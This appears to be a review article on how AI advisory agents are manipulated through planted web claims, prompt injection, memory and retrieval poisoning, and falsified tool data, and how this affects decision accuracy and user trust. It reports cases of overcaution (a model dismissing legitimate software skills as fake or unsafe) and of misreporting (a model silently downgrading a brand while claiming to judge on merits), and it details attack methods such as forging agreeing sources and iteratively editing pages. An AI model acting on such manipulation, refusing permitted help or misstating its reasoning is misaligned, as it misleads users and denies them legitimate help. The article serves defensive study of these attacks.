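# Adversarial manipulation of AI agents' recommendations and its effect on decision accuracy and user trust

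## How an advisory agent reaches a recommendation, and how harm from manipulation is measured

An advisory agent is an AI system that gathers information, often with tools such as web search or a price feed, and recommends a choice to a person or another program. Most such agents run on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue the text it receives. People ask them which software supplier to hire, whether a game suits a child, or where to put their savings. Adversarial manipulation means deliberately altering what an agent reads, remembers or receives as instructions to change what it recommends. Whoever does this is called the adversary. The term does not cover errors the model makes on its own, such as misreading a table of fees.

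Manipulation can reduce decision accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct, whoever makes them. It can also damage trust, the user's belief that the agent's advice is dependable, and that damage can outlast the attack. Most research on attacks has not examined either effect. In *Position*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) screened 9,275 papers on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) and found nine that engaged seriously with the people who use the system. Much of the screening was automatic, so nine may be an undercount, but the true figure would have to be many times larger before such papers stopped being rare. They call an attack that fools the model "only halfway successful", because someone still has to base a decision on the wrong output.

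### From the saver's question to the saver's decision

Suppose a saver who will retire in twenty years and dislikes large swings in value asks an agent which of five funds suits her. We assume that exactly one of the five is right for her, so that we can count correct and incorrect recommendations.

The agent rarely answers in a single step. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes the common pattern, known as ReAct, in which the model reasons about what it needs, calls a tool, reads the result, and repeats the process. The loop ends when the agent has an answer, exhausts its budget, or refuses.

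In retrieval, which usually comes early, the agent searches the web or a document collection for passages close in meaning to the question and gives the best matches to the language model. Anyone who can get text into those matches can influence the agent's later steps. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, calls this adversary a malicious content provider and notes that such a person need never use the agent. The taxonomy of attacks on AI systems from the US standards institute NIST (2025) calls the required access "resource control", meaning the ability to modify documents or web pages that the model will take in while running. On the open web, owning a website is enough, so manipulated web pages are the easiest way in. A bank's private collection of fund reports is harder to reach because the adversary needs write access to the collection or to the process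 that indexes it.

Next the agent fetches figures through its tools, perhaps each fund's fee and past returns or the saver's balance. To tamper with these figures, the adversary must control a service that the agent already depends on, by breaking into it or by supplying the agent's operator with a doctored plug-in. That takes more skill than putting up a web page, but it may also work better, because users have little reason to suspect a number from a data feed.

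Many assistants also keep a memory, a store of notes that persists from one conversation to the next and might include the saver's dislike of risk. An attacker can need very little access to alter it. Microsoft (2026) found companies placing "Summarize with AI" buttons on their sites. A visitor only has to click the button once to open their own assistant with a request already typed in, part of which asks the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft's researchers counted 50 distinct attempts from 31 companies, including finance firms, and every case involved a real business. The effect of these attempts varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft does not report how many recommendations changed. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) considers an adversary who doesn't need the victim to click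 anything. This adversary is an ordinary user, with no special privileges and no direct access to the store, who sends the agent queries until false records are stored in its memory and affect its answers to someone else.

Standing instructions are the text an operator uses to set the agent's role. NIST's example is a financial assistant instructed to be concise. An operator may also add ranking rules, such as listing cheaper funds first. Changing any of this text requires insider access or a break-in that gives the same access.

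Software then joins the operator's instructions, the saver's question, the retrieved pages and the tool results into one continuous sequence for the language model. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* stresses that only marker symbols, and nothing in the model's architecture, separate the parts. NIST compares the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In the same way, a sentence inside a fund's fact sheet can work as an instruction, which is called "prompt injection". Limits on who can write to each part therefore become less reliable, because an adversary who is only allowed to supply data may be able to give the model instructions.

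An adversary can also alter the model itself, though mostly long before the saver consults the agent. Developers collect training text from across the internet, and NIST notes that an adversary can buy lapsed web domains on a published list of training sources and change what they serve. Others might offer a doctored model for free and wait for developers to build on it.

The model outputs a recommendation with an explanation, such as a fund and the reasons for choosing it. The adversary doesn't need to interfere at this stage, because the altered input has already affected the output. The explanation deserves separate attention because it can be wrong when the recommendation is right, and vice versa. *AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, sorts attacks by the part of the agent they target. One class covers attacks that use the agent's output to exploit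 the biases of the human who oversees it. The researchers consider this class more theoretical than the others for now.

Last, the saver decides whether to buy the recommended fund, buy another, or buy nothing. If the agent's output goes straight to a program that places the order, the program buys the recommended fund without this step.

Experiments usually give the adversary only one of these openings at a time. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026), for example, lets the adversary control the user's request, outside content, the memory, or an add-on skill, and holds the model and its surrounding software fixed. This makes each channel's effect easier to measure. But a fund promoter with a website can put both slanted text and a memory link on the same page, so single-channel results may understate what even a modest adversary can do.

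### What the adversary is after

A fund company that manipulates an agent into recommending its product wants only to steer users to that option. Franklin and colleagues name commercial actors seeking covert endorsements among the likely attackers. Steering works best if the agent still gives good advice on everything else, such as mortgages and pensions, because users buy the fund on the strength of the agent's reputation.

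Researchers normally score steering by attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent produces the output the adversary wanted. A successful attack does not always harm the user. If the promoted fund happens to be the right choice for one saver in five, an attack that succeeds every time still leaves 20% of savers with correct advice, and some of the rest will ignore the recommendation.

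Another adversary may want the advice to be generally wrong, without preferring any particular wrong answer. NIST's category of integrity violation, which means forcing a system to perform poorly at its intended purpose, covers both this and steering. Widespread errors are easier to notice, however. Fan and colleagues argue that users who see a few conspicuous mistakes stop relying on the system, which leaves the attack with nobody to mislead. They describe this as a self-limiting loop. How quickly users stop relying on the system must depend on how soon they discover the mistakes, and it can take years to discover that a fund was a poor choice.

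An adversary who wants users to abandon a good system needs only that same loop. A rival adviser might provoke a handful of embarrassing errors, then stop and let the savers leave. The nearest NIST category is availability breakdown, in which an adversary disrupts other people's access to a system. The fit is loose because the agent is still running and its advice is sound again, but the saver has stopped asking for it. An evaluation that counts only wrong outputs would miss this harm, which consists of correct advice going unused.

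### Trust is a belief, reliance is a behaviour

Measuring that kind of harm requires separating trust from reliance, which studies have often conflated. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses Lee and See's (2004) definition of trust as an attitude, held under uncertainty and vulnerability, that an agent will help a person reach their goals. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. Reliance is what the person then does, and researchers usually measure it by how often the final decision follows the advice. Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice.

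A person's trust score on a questionnaire can differ from their observed behaviour. In the framework that the National Academies describe, trust combines with self-confidence and other attitudes to form an intention, and workload and task demands then help determine what the person does. A saver who rates the agent 4 out of 10 may still take its recommendation if the application closes in ten minutes, while one who rates it 9 may check every line of a prospectus because they enjoy reading them. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, add that people may rate a system highly simply because it agrees with them. The National Academies also cite evidence that distrust is related to trust but is a separate attitude. If so, a low trust score need not mean active suspicion.

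Trust ratings can still help predict whether people will follow an AI's advice. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), lay people answered science questions and doctors made diagnoses, 30 problems each. For each problem, participants decided alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence, decided again, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust from 0 to 10. Across the study's three settings, the correlation between this rating and switching to the AI's answer on the next problem was 0.80 to 0.95. The correlation with switching to a wrong answer was weaker, at 0.50 to 0.78.

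Two features of the design probably inflate these figures. The researchers pooled decisions by trust level before correlating them, which smooths out differences between individuals. Participants also learned after every problem whether the AI had been right, feedback that savers don't get. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried the reverse inference, estimating trust from features of the interaction alone, but their methods could not reliably identify when it was high or low.

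The trust rating was related to the kind of error doctors did make. Doctors with high trust accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Each extreme came with more errors of one kind, so neither raising trust as a design goal nor lowering it in response to an attack is a good approach.

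These percentages leave out every case in which the doctor and the AI agreed from the start. Studies differ on whether to count such cases, which matters for measuring manipulation. Suppose the saver already leans towards an overpriced fund, a manipulated agent recommends the same one, and she buys it. The traditional view, as Raees and Papangelis call it, counts this as overreliance because the advice was wrong and her final decision matches it. The newer "appropriateness" view excludes it because she never changed her mind. This isolates the influence of the advice more cleanly, but it misses an adversary who confirms mistakes people were about to make, and who may have stopped her from reconsidering.

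Decision accuracy, which 16 of the 22 reviewed experiments report, avoids that argument because it is measured without regard to how the user reached the decision. As a result, very different users can get the same score. Someone who copies an agent that is right 90% of the time scores 90%, and so does an expert who weighs each recommendation and is right equally often. An attack that makes the agent wrong more often would sharply lower the copier's accuracy but might barely affect the expert's.

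### A formula for decision accuracy

A small formula shows how the pieces fit together:

A = (1 − m)[c + (1 − c)h] + m(1 − w)h

A is decision accuracy, m is the share of advice that is wrong, and h is users' accuracy when they decide alone. Users follow right advice at rate c and wrong advice at rate w. Those who follow the advice are right exactly when it is right, and those who set it aside are right with probability h either way.

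Here, "follow" means only giving up one's own answer for the agent's, because a user who ignores correct advice can still choose the same fund unaided. This makes c and w closely related to the rates Srinivasan and Thomason report, which count only cases where the user and the AI initially disagree. Their overreliance rate corresponds to w, and one minus their underreliance rate corresponds to c. The match is exact when there are two options and users never abandon an answer the AI shares.

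As an illustration, let h = 0.7, which is close to the unaided accuracy of Srinivasan and Thomason's participants (67% for the lay people, 74% for the doctors). Suppose users follow 90% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice. These rates are chosen to represent a trusting user and are well above the doctors' rates. If 5% of the advice is wrong, accuracy is 93.6%, a large gain over the 70% users achieve without help. If an attack raises the share of wrong advice to 30%, accuracy drops to 76.3%.

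At that point the agent still does more good than harm. Subtracting h from the formula shows why, and where it stops being true:

A − h = (1 − m)c(1 − h) − mwh

The first product is the gain from users who would have been wrong alone but followed correct advice, and the second is the loss from users who would have been right alone but followed wrong advice. With the values above, the gain and loss are equal at m = 0.39, and at higher m the saver would do better without the agent. Savers who decide better on their own reach that point at a lower m, because they have less to gain from the advice and more to lose.

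Suppose the attack ends and m returns to 0.05, but users have noticed the attack and become wary. They now follow only half of the right advice (c = 0.5) and a fifth of the wrong advice (w = 0.2), so accuracy is 83.6%. Users are 10 points less accurate than before the attack, even though the agent is as good as it was then. An adversary who wants people to abandon a good system achieves this loss, which is more than half of the 17 points lost during the attack.

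| Share of advice that is wrong | Trusting user (c = 0.9, w = 0.6) | Wary user (c = 0.5, w = 0.2) | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93.6% | 83.6% | 70% |
| 30% | 76.3% | 76.3% | 70% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 70.5% | 70% |

*Illustrative figures, with h = 0.7 throughout.*

With these values, the trusting user and the wary user do equally well when 30% of the advice is wrong. The wary user does better if the share is higher and worse if it is lower. Whether a loss of trust harms or protects the saver therefore depends on how much of the advice is still wrong, which the saver cannot know.

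The formula assumes that h is the same on questions where the advice is right, questions where it is wrong, and questions where the user rejects it. Fan and colleagues make much the same assumption in their simulations. They fix human accuracy at 90%, use the AI's decision when reliance is high enough and the human's otherwise, and assume that the attack does not affect the human's judgement.

This assumption is convenient but probably false, because an adversary has good reason to target questions that people cannot check. Suppose savers deciding alone get only 40% of the attacked questions right, and still 70% of the others. If 30% of the advice is wrong and the savers have the trusting user's habits, accuracy falls to 72.7%, below the 76.3% in the table. Without the agent, the same savers would get only 61% of that mix of questions right, so the advice adds nearly 12 points to their accuracy,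 compared with about 6 in the table. Final accuracy falls while the value of the advice rises, so a study that reports only one of them could mislead. Another problem with h remains whatever questions are chosen. It is measured on people who never saw the advice, and their accuracy may be a poor guide to that of a saver who reads a persuasive case for the wrong fund and then rejects it.

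## Planted web content and injected instructions

An adversary who can get text onto a page that a saver's agent reads can plant a false claim or inject an instruction. A planted claim gives the agent false evidence, for instance that a certain fund has the lowest fees in its class, and leaves the agent to draw the conclusion. With an injected instruction, or prompt injection, the adversary tells the agent to put that fund first. Many attacks combine the two. Injected instructions are easier to catch because a command to an agent looks out of place in a fund's fact sheet, so developers can train a model to spot it. A false statement about fees is harder to catch because it looks like the information the agent was searching for.

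Planted claims and injected instructions reach an agent by the same routes. A search engine returns each result's title, address and snippet, the short extract under the link. Some agents read only that, while others fetch the whole page. An adversary can write in the visible text or in places people rarely see, such as image descriptions and the page's metadata. Hidden text reaches the model only if the software that converts the page keeps it. Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, captured 110 web sources through Anthropic's page-fetching tool and found metadata in 101 and image descriptions in 96. None of the captured text contained HTML comments, which are notes in a page's code that browsers do not display. The researchers did not write these pages, so they cannot tell whether the tool strips comments or the pages never had any.

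### Pages that agents keep retrieving

A planted claim has no effect unless the agent retrieves the page it is on. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied agents that break a question into many searches and combine the results into a long report with citations. They found that an adversary often doesn't need to predict the queries these agents write, because on many topics the searches keep leading to the same few pages, some of which are Reddit threads or other pages that anyone can add to.

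The team put 176 questions on 11 topics through three open-source agents called STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The topics included antivirus software, cryptocurrency and how to cancel a Comcast contract. For each page u, the researchers define a recurrence score, the share of a topic's questions for which the agent retrieves that page:

ρ(u) = (1/|Q|) Σ 1[u ∈ R(q)], summed over every question q in Q

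Here Q is the set of questions on the topic and R(q) is the set of pages the agent retrieves for question q. The bracket equals 1 if u is in R(q) and 0 if it isn't, so a thread retrieved for 12 of 16 questions scores 0.75. User-written pages made up 17% to 23% of what the agents retrieved. In at least 10 of the 11 topics, each agent retrieved the same user-written page for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube page for 11 different product comparisons. On weight-loss supplements, no agent had more than one recurring user-written page, perhaps because health authorities' websites fill the results.

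Recurrence measures only a page's reach. The agent may retrieve a page and ignore it, or cite it without naming the product that the adversary is promoting. Zhang and colleagues therefore recorded three events separately: exposure (the agent received the altered text), citation (the report cited the altered page) and mention (the report named the promoted product). No report named the product without exposure, which gives

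P(mention) = P(exposure) × P(mention | exposure)

For the attack, they took the user-written page that each agent retrieved most often on each topic and added about 13 words to its search snippet, promoting an invented product or business. Their software intercepted the search results on the way to the agent and added the words whenever that page came up, so they didn't have to change the live web.

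| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Citation, all runs | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Mention, all runs | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Citation, exposed runs only | 100% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Mention, exposed runs only | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

*One altered page per topic, about 13 added words.*

The agents mention the planted text in 22% to 37% of all runs, which is the rate that applies to someone who asks one of them about a targeted topic. The paper's abstract gives 38–51% as the share of reports that cite the text, but those figures are mention rates among only the runs in which the agent was exposed to it.

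Altering three pages per topic raised that rate to between 33% and 46%. Altering every retrieved page from one Reddit community raised STORM's rate to 51%, but OmniThink's stayed at 20% even though it received the planted text in 86% of runs. OmniThink passes on only the passages closest in meaning to the section it is writing, and the researchers credit this step with filtering out some of the planted text.

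The adversary needs to add only about one sentence. On the Comcast questions, adding 8 words got the product mentioned in 15% to 43% of exposed runs, depending on the agent. With 21 words, the rate reached 100% for Co-STORM and 89% for STORM, and longer texts raised it little or not at all. These rates are rough. With 13 words, Co-STORM named the product in 72% of exposed runs in this test but in 41% on the same topic in the main experiment.

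The snippet experiment favors the adversary by assuming that the search engine will pick the planted words for its extract. A second experiment drops that assumption by having the agents read whole Reddit threads. The planted passage, about 130 words long, came at the end of the thread, where software that shortens long pages is most likely to cut it off. It made up at most 4% of the text the agents retrieved. Reports still named the product in 30% to 53% of exposed runs, or 18% to 31% of all runs. This result is the more convincing of the two. Neither experiment accounts for moderators deleting the post. All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was already old in 2026, so a stronger model might resist the planted text better.

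Because the researchers refused to post false claims on the live web, they counted how often commercial agents cited user-written pages instead of testing the agents directly. These pages received 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports and 0.4% in OpenAI Deep Research's. OpenAI's agent therefore looks harder to influence through user-written pages, although an agent can read pages that it never cites.

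After an early version of the paper became public, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements acknowledged that people were already attempting such attacks. In response, the team adapted 460 questions from these kinds of communities, mostly about substances with little evidence behind them, and planted text promoting a compound that doesn't exist. Co-STORM received the planted text in 99 runs (21.5%), cited it in 97 and named the compound in 46, which is 10% of all runs and 46.5% of those that received the text. The overall rate was lower than before because the questions were more varied and the same page came up less often. When Co-STORM received the text, the attack worked about as well as on the other topics.

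### Filtering sources, inputs and outputs

Blocking user-written sites stops the attack on those sites. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight of them, Co-STORM drew on 10.2 sources per question instead of 12.5, and an AI grader's average score for its reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers still conclude that blocking degrades the reports. They argue, plausibly, that such scores are insensitive to the loss of first-hand experience, but the drop they measured is very small. For a question about funds, blocking Reddit may be worth the loss, although it would not stop a fund promoter who owns a website.

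A finer filter would use a language model to screen each retrieved passage. Screening every user-written passage would add 7% to 11% to the number of model calls, and screening every passage from any source would add 33% to 61%. The researchers calculated these increases but did not measure how many planted passages such a screen would catch.

They did test detectors that need less computation and use perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. Some older attacks used garbled strings of characters, which have high perplexity, but the planted sentences had slightly lower perplexity than genuine posts because they were more fluent. A filter that removes improbable text would therefore throw out genuine posts and keep the advertisement. The best of three detectors scored 0.675 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

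In the output test, poisoned reports did not look odd beside clean reports on the same question. The two were more alike (0.86 to 0.89 on a similarity score) than pairs of clean reports on different questions from the same topic (0.72 to 0.80). This comparison is weak, since reports on the same question should be more alike than reports on different ones. Two clean runs of the same question would have been a better baseline. Even so, a check for strange reports would probably miss the attack, because it changes so little of the report.

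### Why some models endorse planted claims and others don't

Zhang and colleagues kept the model fixed and asked whether planted text reaches it. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the adversary already has a top place in the search results and compares how 13 models respond. Its test, SearchGEO, has 44 questions on health, finance, law and consumer technology, each with a product or service for the adversary to promote. Every model answered each question once with clean search results and six times with manipulated ones, which covered five attack modes, one of them in two versions. This gives 308 cases per model, and the 264 with manipulated results count towards the success rate.

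| What the adversary does | Average success, 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Hides an instruction in the page's code | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hides false evidence in the page's code | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| Puts the claim in the snippet only | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Forges one authoritative source | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Forges three sources that agree | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Forges an authority and two sources that cite it | 37.2% | 65.9% |

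*Success means that the answer recommended the adversary's product, as judged by an AI model.*

The overall attack success rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. The attacks in the first two rows hide text in the same places, but on Gemini 3 Flash, hidden evidence worked far better than hidden instructions.

Agreement between sources mattered most. In a separate test on Gemini 3 Flash, one forged source succeeded 39% of the time, two different ones 55% and three 77%. Repeating the same forged institution did not raise the success rate, and the position of the forgeries in the results had no significant effect. The model apparently weighs the number of distinct sources without checking whether they share an author.

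Some attacks that failed to win a recommendation still influenced the answer. Chen and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how far it had shifted towards the adversary's goal. When the chain of citing sources failed, 15% of answers still shifted by at least 0.3, compared with only 2.5% to 2.7% when hidden-text attacks failed. About 2.5% of answers would probably shift that much without an attack, so most of the 15% looks like real influence.

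The models that resisted did so in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged the forged results as possibly coordinated and answered from the remaining sources. GPT-5.4-mini, with an attack success rate of 0.8%, averaged 1.36 searches per case, which suggests that it relied on what it had learned in training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 4.9 searches per case and had an attack success rate of 9.1%. These explanations are based on transcripts and search counts, and have not been tested as causes.

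If the explanation for GPT-5.4-mini is right, the model should do badly on products too new to appear in its training data. A second experiment, on recommendations of skills, fits that prediction. Skills are add-on packages for software agents such as OpenClaw, and a recommendation takes the form of a command that installs the package. Chen and colleagues forged three pages praising an invented skill in each of ten high-stakes scenarios. GPT-5.4-mini recommended the invented skill and printed the install command in all ten, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the skill every time. In a wider test of 18 cases across three families of agent software, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 invented skills, the larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16 and Claude accepted none.

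Even in the clean runs, which had no forged pages, Claude failed to give a useful answer in any of the ten OpenClaw scenarios, and in eight it wrongly dismissed OpenClaw or its skills as fake or unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini handled all ten well. An attack success rate of zero is therefore not enough to show whether an agent used good judgement or refused everything unfamiliar, which would also deny users help with legitimate products.

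The instructions and software around the model also affect attack success. Adding security advice to the standing instructions reduced attack success only from 31.4% to 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash, but from 17.4% to 6.1% on MiniMax-M2.7. Running the models inside OpenClaw's default setup made MiniMax-M2.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash more resistant. On Gemini 3 Flash, however, it raised the success rate of the single forged authority by 31.8 percentage points, and the researchers did not isolate the component responsible.

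Chen and colleagues fixed the text of each attack in advance, but a real adversary can look at the answer, edit the page and try again. In the SIREN experiment, an attacking model rewrote one page up to 20 times and was told the promoted business's rank after each attempt. The businesses were real restaurants, hotels and tour operators, and the other sources stayed the same. The promoted business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials (50%) on two Claude models, but never in 160 replays with unedited pages. The 50% combines a full run of 23 editing techniques, which succeeded in 43% of trials, with a second run on new questions, which used eight techniques that had already done well and succeeded in 69%.

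In the full run, Claude Sonnet 5 withstood all 46 first attempts, which is consistent with the zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in SearchGEO. By the twentieth attempt, the attack had succeeded in 26% of trials. Caville and colleagues then replayed the successful pages in fresh sessions, and the business came first again in 94% of replays on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58% on Sonnet 5. A page that succeeds once against Sonnet 5 may therefore fail the next time, but it will still mislead many users. The adversary would make slower progress on the live web, where a search engine has to pick up each new version of the page.

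In one of these trials, a tour operator planted claims in the link and image descriptions of its own website. General praise got it an honourable mention. When the attacking model copied the style of the rivals' review counts and star ratings, the operator rose to second place, and Sonnet 5 attributed the claim to the business, writing that it "markets itself as" top-rated. On the ninth attempt, the operator reached first place, and Sonnet 5 stated the invented statistic as fact.

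The experiment also supports the view that claims are harder to resist than instructions. In visible text, planted claims and ready-made rankings got the promoted option ranked first in 83% of trials, compared with 17% for instructions. With only 12 trials of each kind, the size of the gap is uncertain. Sonnet 5 sometimes recognised that an instruction had been planted and named the page it came from.

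### When an instruction hurts the brand it promotes

When a model recognises an injected instruction to recommend a product, it can end up recommending that product less often. Paeng (2026), in *The Injection Paradox*, gave models 40 Korean documents about wireless earbuds and counted how often Edifier, a little-known brand, made the top two. Four of the documents covered Edifier, and Paeng inserted an instruction to recommend the brand into one of those four. Edifier's rate rose from 17% to 40% on GPT-4o-mini, but fell from 54% to 8% on Claude Opus 4.6 and from 26% to 8% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It barely changed on Claude Haiku 4.5. When Paeng replaced the instruction with emotional praise and invented authority, the rate on Sonnet went up to 70%.

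To check whether the model was simply ignoring the tampered document, Paeng replaced it with a review of a different brand. Opus then recommended Edifier in 28% of trials, compared with 8% when the instruction was in place. When Paeng combined the instruction with the sales pitch and a longer text, Opus recommended Edifier in none of 50 trials. It seems that the tampering also discredited the three honest documents about Edifier. The evidence for this comes only from Opus. Sonnet recommended Edifier in 8% of trials both with the document removed and with the instruction added, as expected if it had merely disregarded the tampered document.

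Opus did not disclose that it was marking Edifier down, so someone reading its explanation would think it had judged the brand fairly. In one variant, Opus had to check every document for injections before answering. It found the instruction in every trial and said in 96% of them that it would judge the products on their merits, but it ranked Edifier in the top two in only 4% of trials.

Paeng attributes the effect to safety training, but the GPT models and Haiku also have safety training. The experiment compares model families that differ in many ways, so it doesn't establish the cause.

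Paeng raises the possibility that a rival could exploit this by planting a clumsy instruction in a document about a competitor. The experiment comes close to testing this, because nothing in the text identifies who planted the instruction, but it leaves out retrieval, since all 40 documents went straight to the model. Better-covered brands were harmed less. With the combined version, Apple's recommendation rate on Opus fell from 76% to 42%, and Samsung's fell by 14 points, which could be due to chance. The same kind of tampering raised recommendations on all four GPT models that Paeng tried, so a rival who doesn't know which assistant customers use would promote the competitor to some of them.

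### Rankers and private document collections

SearchGEO assumes a high place in the search results. Some search systems use a language model to reorder results, and an instruction inserted into a passage may be enough to move it to the top. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, gave such rankers two or four passages, added an instruction to one that the ranker had not chosen, and counted how often the ranker switched to that passage. Given two passages, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1-mini switched almost every time.

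Larger models were mostly more vulnerable, although the smallest Qwen3 model also switched in nearly every case under one of the two attacks. The exception was Flan-T5, on which attacks succeeded about 3% of the time. It is an older encoder-decoder model, in which one part reads the whole input before another writes the answer. Yin and colleagues suspect that this makes it less sensitive to whatever comes last in the input.

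The researchers also measured the damage to whole rankings with nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten. Llama 3.3 70B's score dropped from 0.73 to 0.07 in the worst case. That figure overstates what one adversary could do, because the researchers put an instruction into every irrelevant document among the 100 candidates. Flan-T5-XL stayed at 0.69 under the same attack. Without the attack, it scored only slightly below Llama, so an operator might lose little ranking quality by choosing it. However, it could not produce a usable ranking when asked to order a whole list at once.

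An adversary who can write to a private document collection may need only one document to mislead a system that uses it. Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, added one text of at most 100 words to a collection and asked questions that the system had answered correctly before. The text names the correct answer, dismisses it as an old mistake and gives a false answer. Removing the denial of the correct answer lowered the attack's success rate by 17 points on average.

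No wording was best everywhere, and the advantage of claims over instructions depended on the model. Across three sets of questions, text written as a direct instruction succeeded 91% to 99% of the time on GPT-5.2 but only 53% to 57% on the newer GPT-5.5. A claim that the correct answer had gone out of date worked best on GPT-5.5 (69% to 91%), while the denial method succeeded 31% to 44% of the time. All these rates are probably too high, because the researchers counted an attack as successful whenever the false answer appeared anywhere in the response, even if the response mentioned it only to reject it.

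Zhurekbay and colleagues also tested five published defences. RobustRAG, which answers from separate groups of documents and takes a vote, cut the denial attack's success rate on a small model, Mistral-7B, from 89% to 17% on one set of questions, but left it at 42% on another set with Llama 3.1 8B. AstuteRAG, which has the model compare the documents with its own knowledge, cut the rate from 69% to 8% on GPT-5.2 but only from 89% to 77% on Mistral-7B. This kind of defence needs a model that already knows the answer, so it would not work for facts more recent than the model's training, such as what a fund charged last month.

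The operator's search settings also change the risk. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested 432 combinations of settings in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*. A method that follows links between related documents lowered the chance of retrieving a poisoned one by 17 percentage points compared with plain keyword search. The gap could be smaller for other attacks, because their poisoned texts repeated the words of the question, which makes keyword search more likely to retrieve them. Retrieving five documents instead of two raised the chance of retrieving a poisoned one by 9 points. Adding a clean second copy of the collection moved the poisoned document down the ranking by about 1.7 places, but poisoning the second copy as well undid nearly all of that.

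### Cases outside the laboratory

The best-documented real case is a stunt by Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, who invented the claim that he could outeat every other tech journalist at hot dogs. Germain writes in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that the work took 20 minutes and that ChatGPT and Google then repeated the claim to anyone who asked. He told Scientific American in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that the idea came from a tip. The planted claim manipulated both systems without any injected instructions. This was about as easy as such an attack gets, because hardly anyone else had written about hot-dog-eating journalists. A false claim about a fund would have to compete with genuine pages. According to Gizmodo, both systems later stopped repeating Germain's claim, and Google's referred to a "misinformation case".

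False support numbers do more harm, but the evidence that scammers plant them to manipulate AI is mixed. According to Gizmodo, the security company Aurascape reported that scammers post their own phone numbers online so that AI systems will pick them up, and that Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews have presented these numbers as real customer service lines. Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* describes fraudsters who put fake support guides on 14 websites they had probably broken into, some belonging to universities and local governments, so that the guides would rank well in search results. An agent that searches the web could easily repeat a number from such a guide, but Graphika's evidence does not establish that the fraudsters were targeting agents as well as search engines.

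An older case differs from both because the chatbot's error was its own. Willison (2024) describes a man who found a suspicious number through Google and asked Meta's chatbot whether it belonged to Facebook. The chatbot said yes, and he lost money to the scammers, who had planted the number for people to find. Willison calls the chatbot's reply a hallucination, meaning the model made it up.

Chatbots that recommend scam shops are checking their sources poorly. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports a test by the company Podqi, which asked chatbots where to buy products from about 151 brands. Risky sites, such as imitations of real retailers, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop and only 9% warned the shopper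 against it. The shops are trying to deceive people, but the test offers no evidence that their owners designed them to influence AI. Smaller brands fared worst, possibly because fewer genuine pages about them compete with the fake ones.

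## False tool data, poisoned memory and one-sided evidence

An adversary who controls a data feed can make it return a false answer when an agent queries it about a fund's risk. The attack doesn't require a place in the search results or an instruction that gets past the model. An agent that reads a false claim on the web may find other pages that contradict it, but it often has only one source for a fund's volatility.

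### Why agents follow false data

Developers want agents to rely on the data their tools return. A language model's knowledge of a stock dates from its training, and models sometimes invent figures, so developers usually have the agent fetch current data and reason from that. When a feed shows that a volatile stock has become stable, the agent is normally right to accept the new data, because stocks do change. But an agent that reliably accepts data from the feed will also accept false figures.

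*Sell Me This Stock*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, tested this by replaying 23-turn investment conversations on eight language models. Each conversation ran twice, once with correct market data and once with altered data. *AgentDrift* (Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the paper that tested seven models, describes the method in more detail.

The agent advised ten investors on ten large US stocks. Each stock had a risk score from 1 (Verizon, for example) to 5 (Tesla), and each investor's stated risk tolerance set a maximum score of 2 for low, 3 for moderate or 5 for high. On every turn the agent could call a market-data tool, a news tool and a memory of the investor's profile before ranking three to five stocks. In the altered sessions, the researchers replaced each risk score r with 6 − r, so Tesla's 5 became a 1. They changed the volatility,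 past losses and expected returns to match, added three slanted headlines, and inserted a highly leveraged fund with a false score of 1.

On the first turn with one cautious investor, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept only stocks that scored 2 or less. With correct data, it recommended Verizon, Procter & Gamble, Linde and ExxonMobil. With altered data, it applied the same rule and recommended Simon Property, 3M and Amazon, which all had a true score of 4. Anyone checking its reasoning for logical mistakes would have found none in either case.

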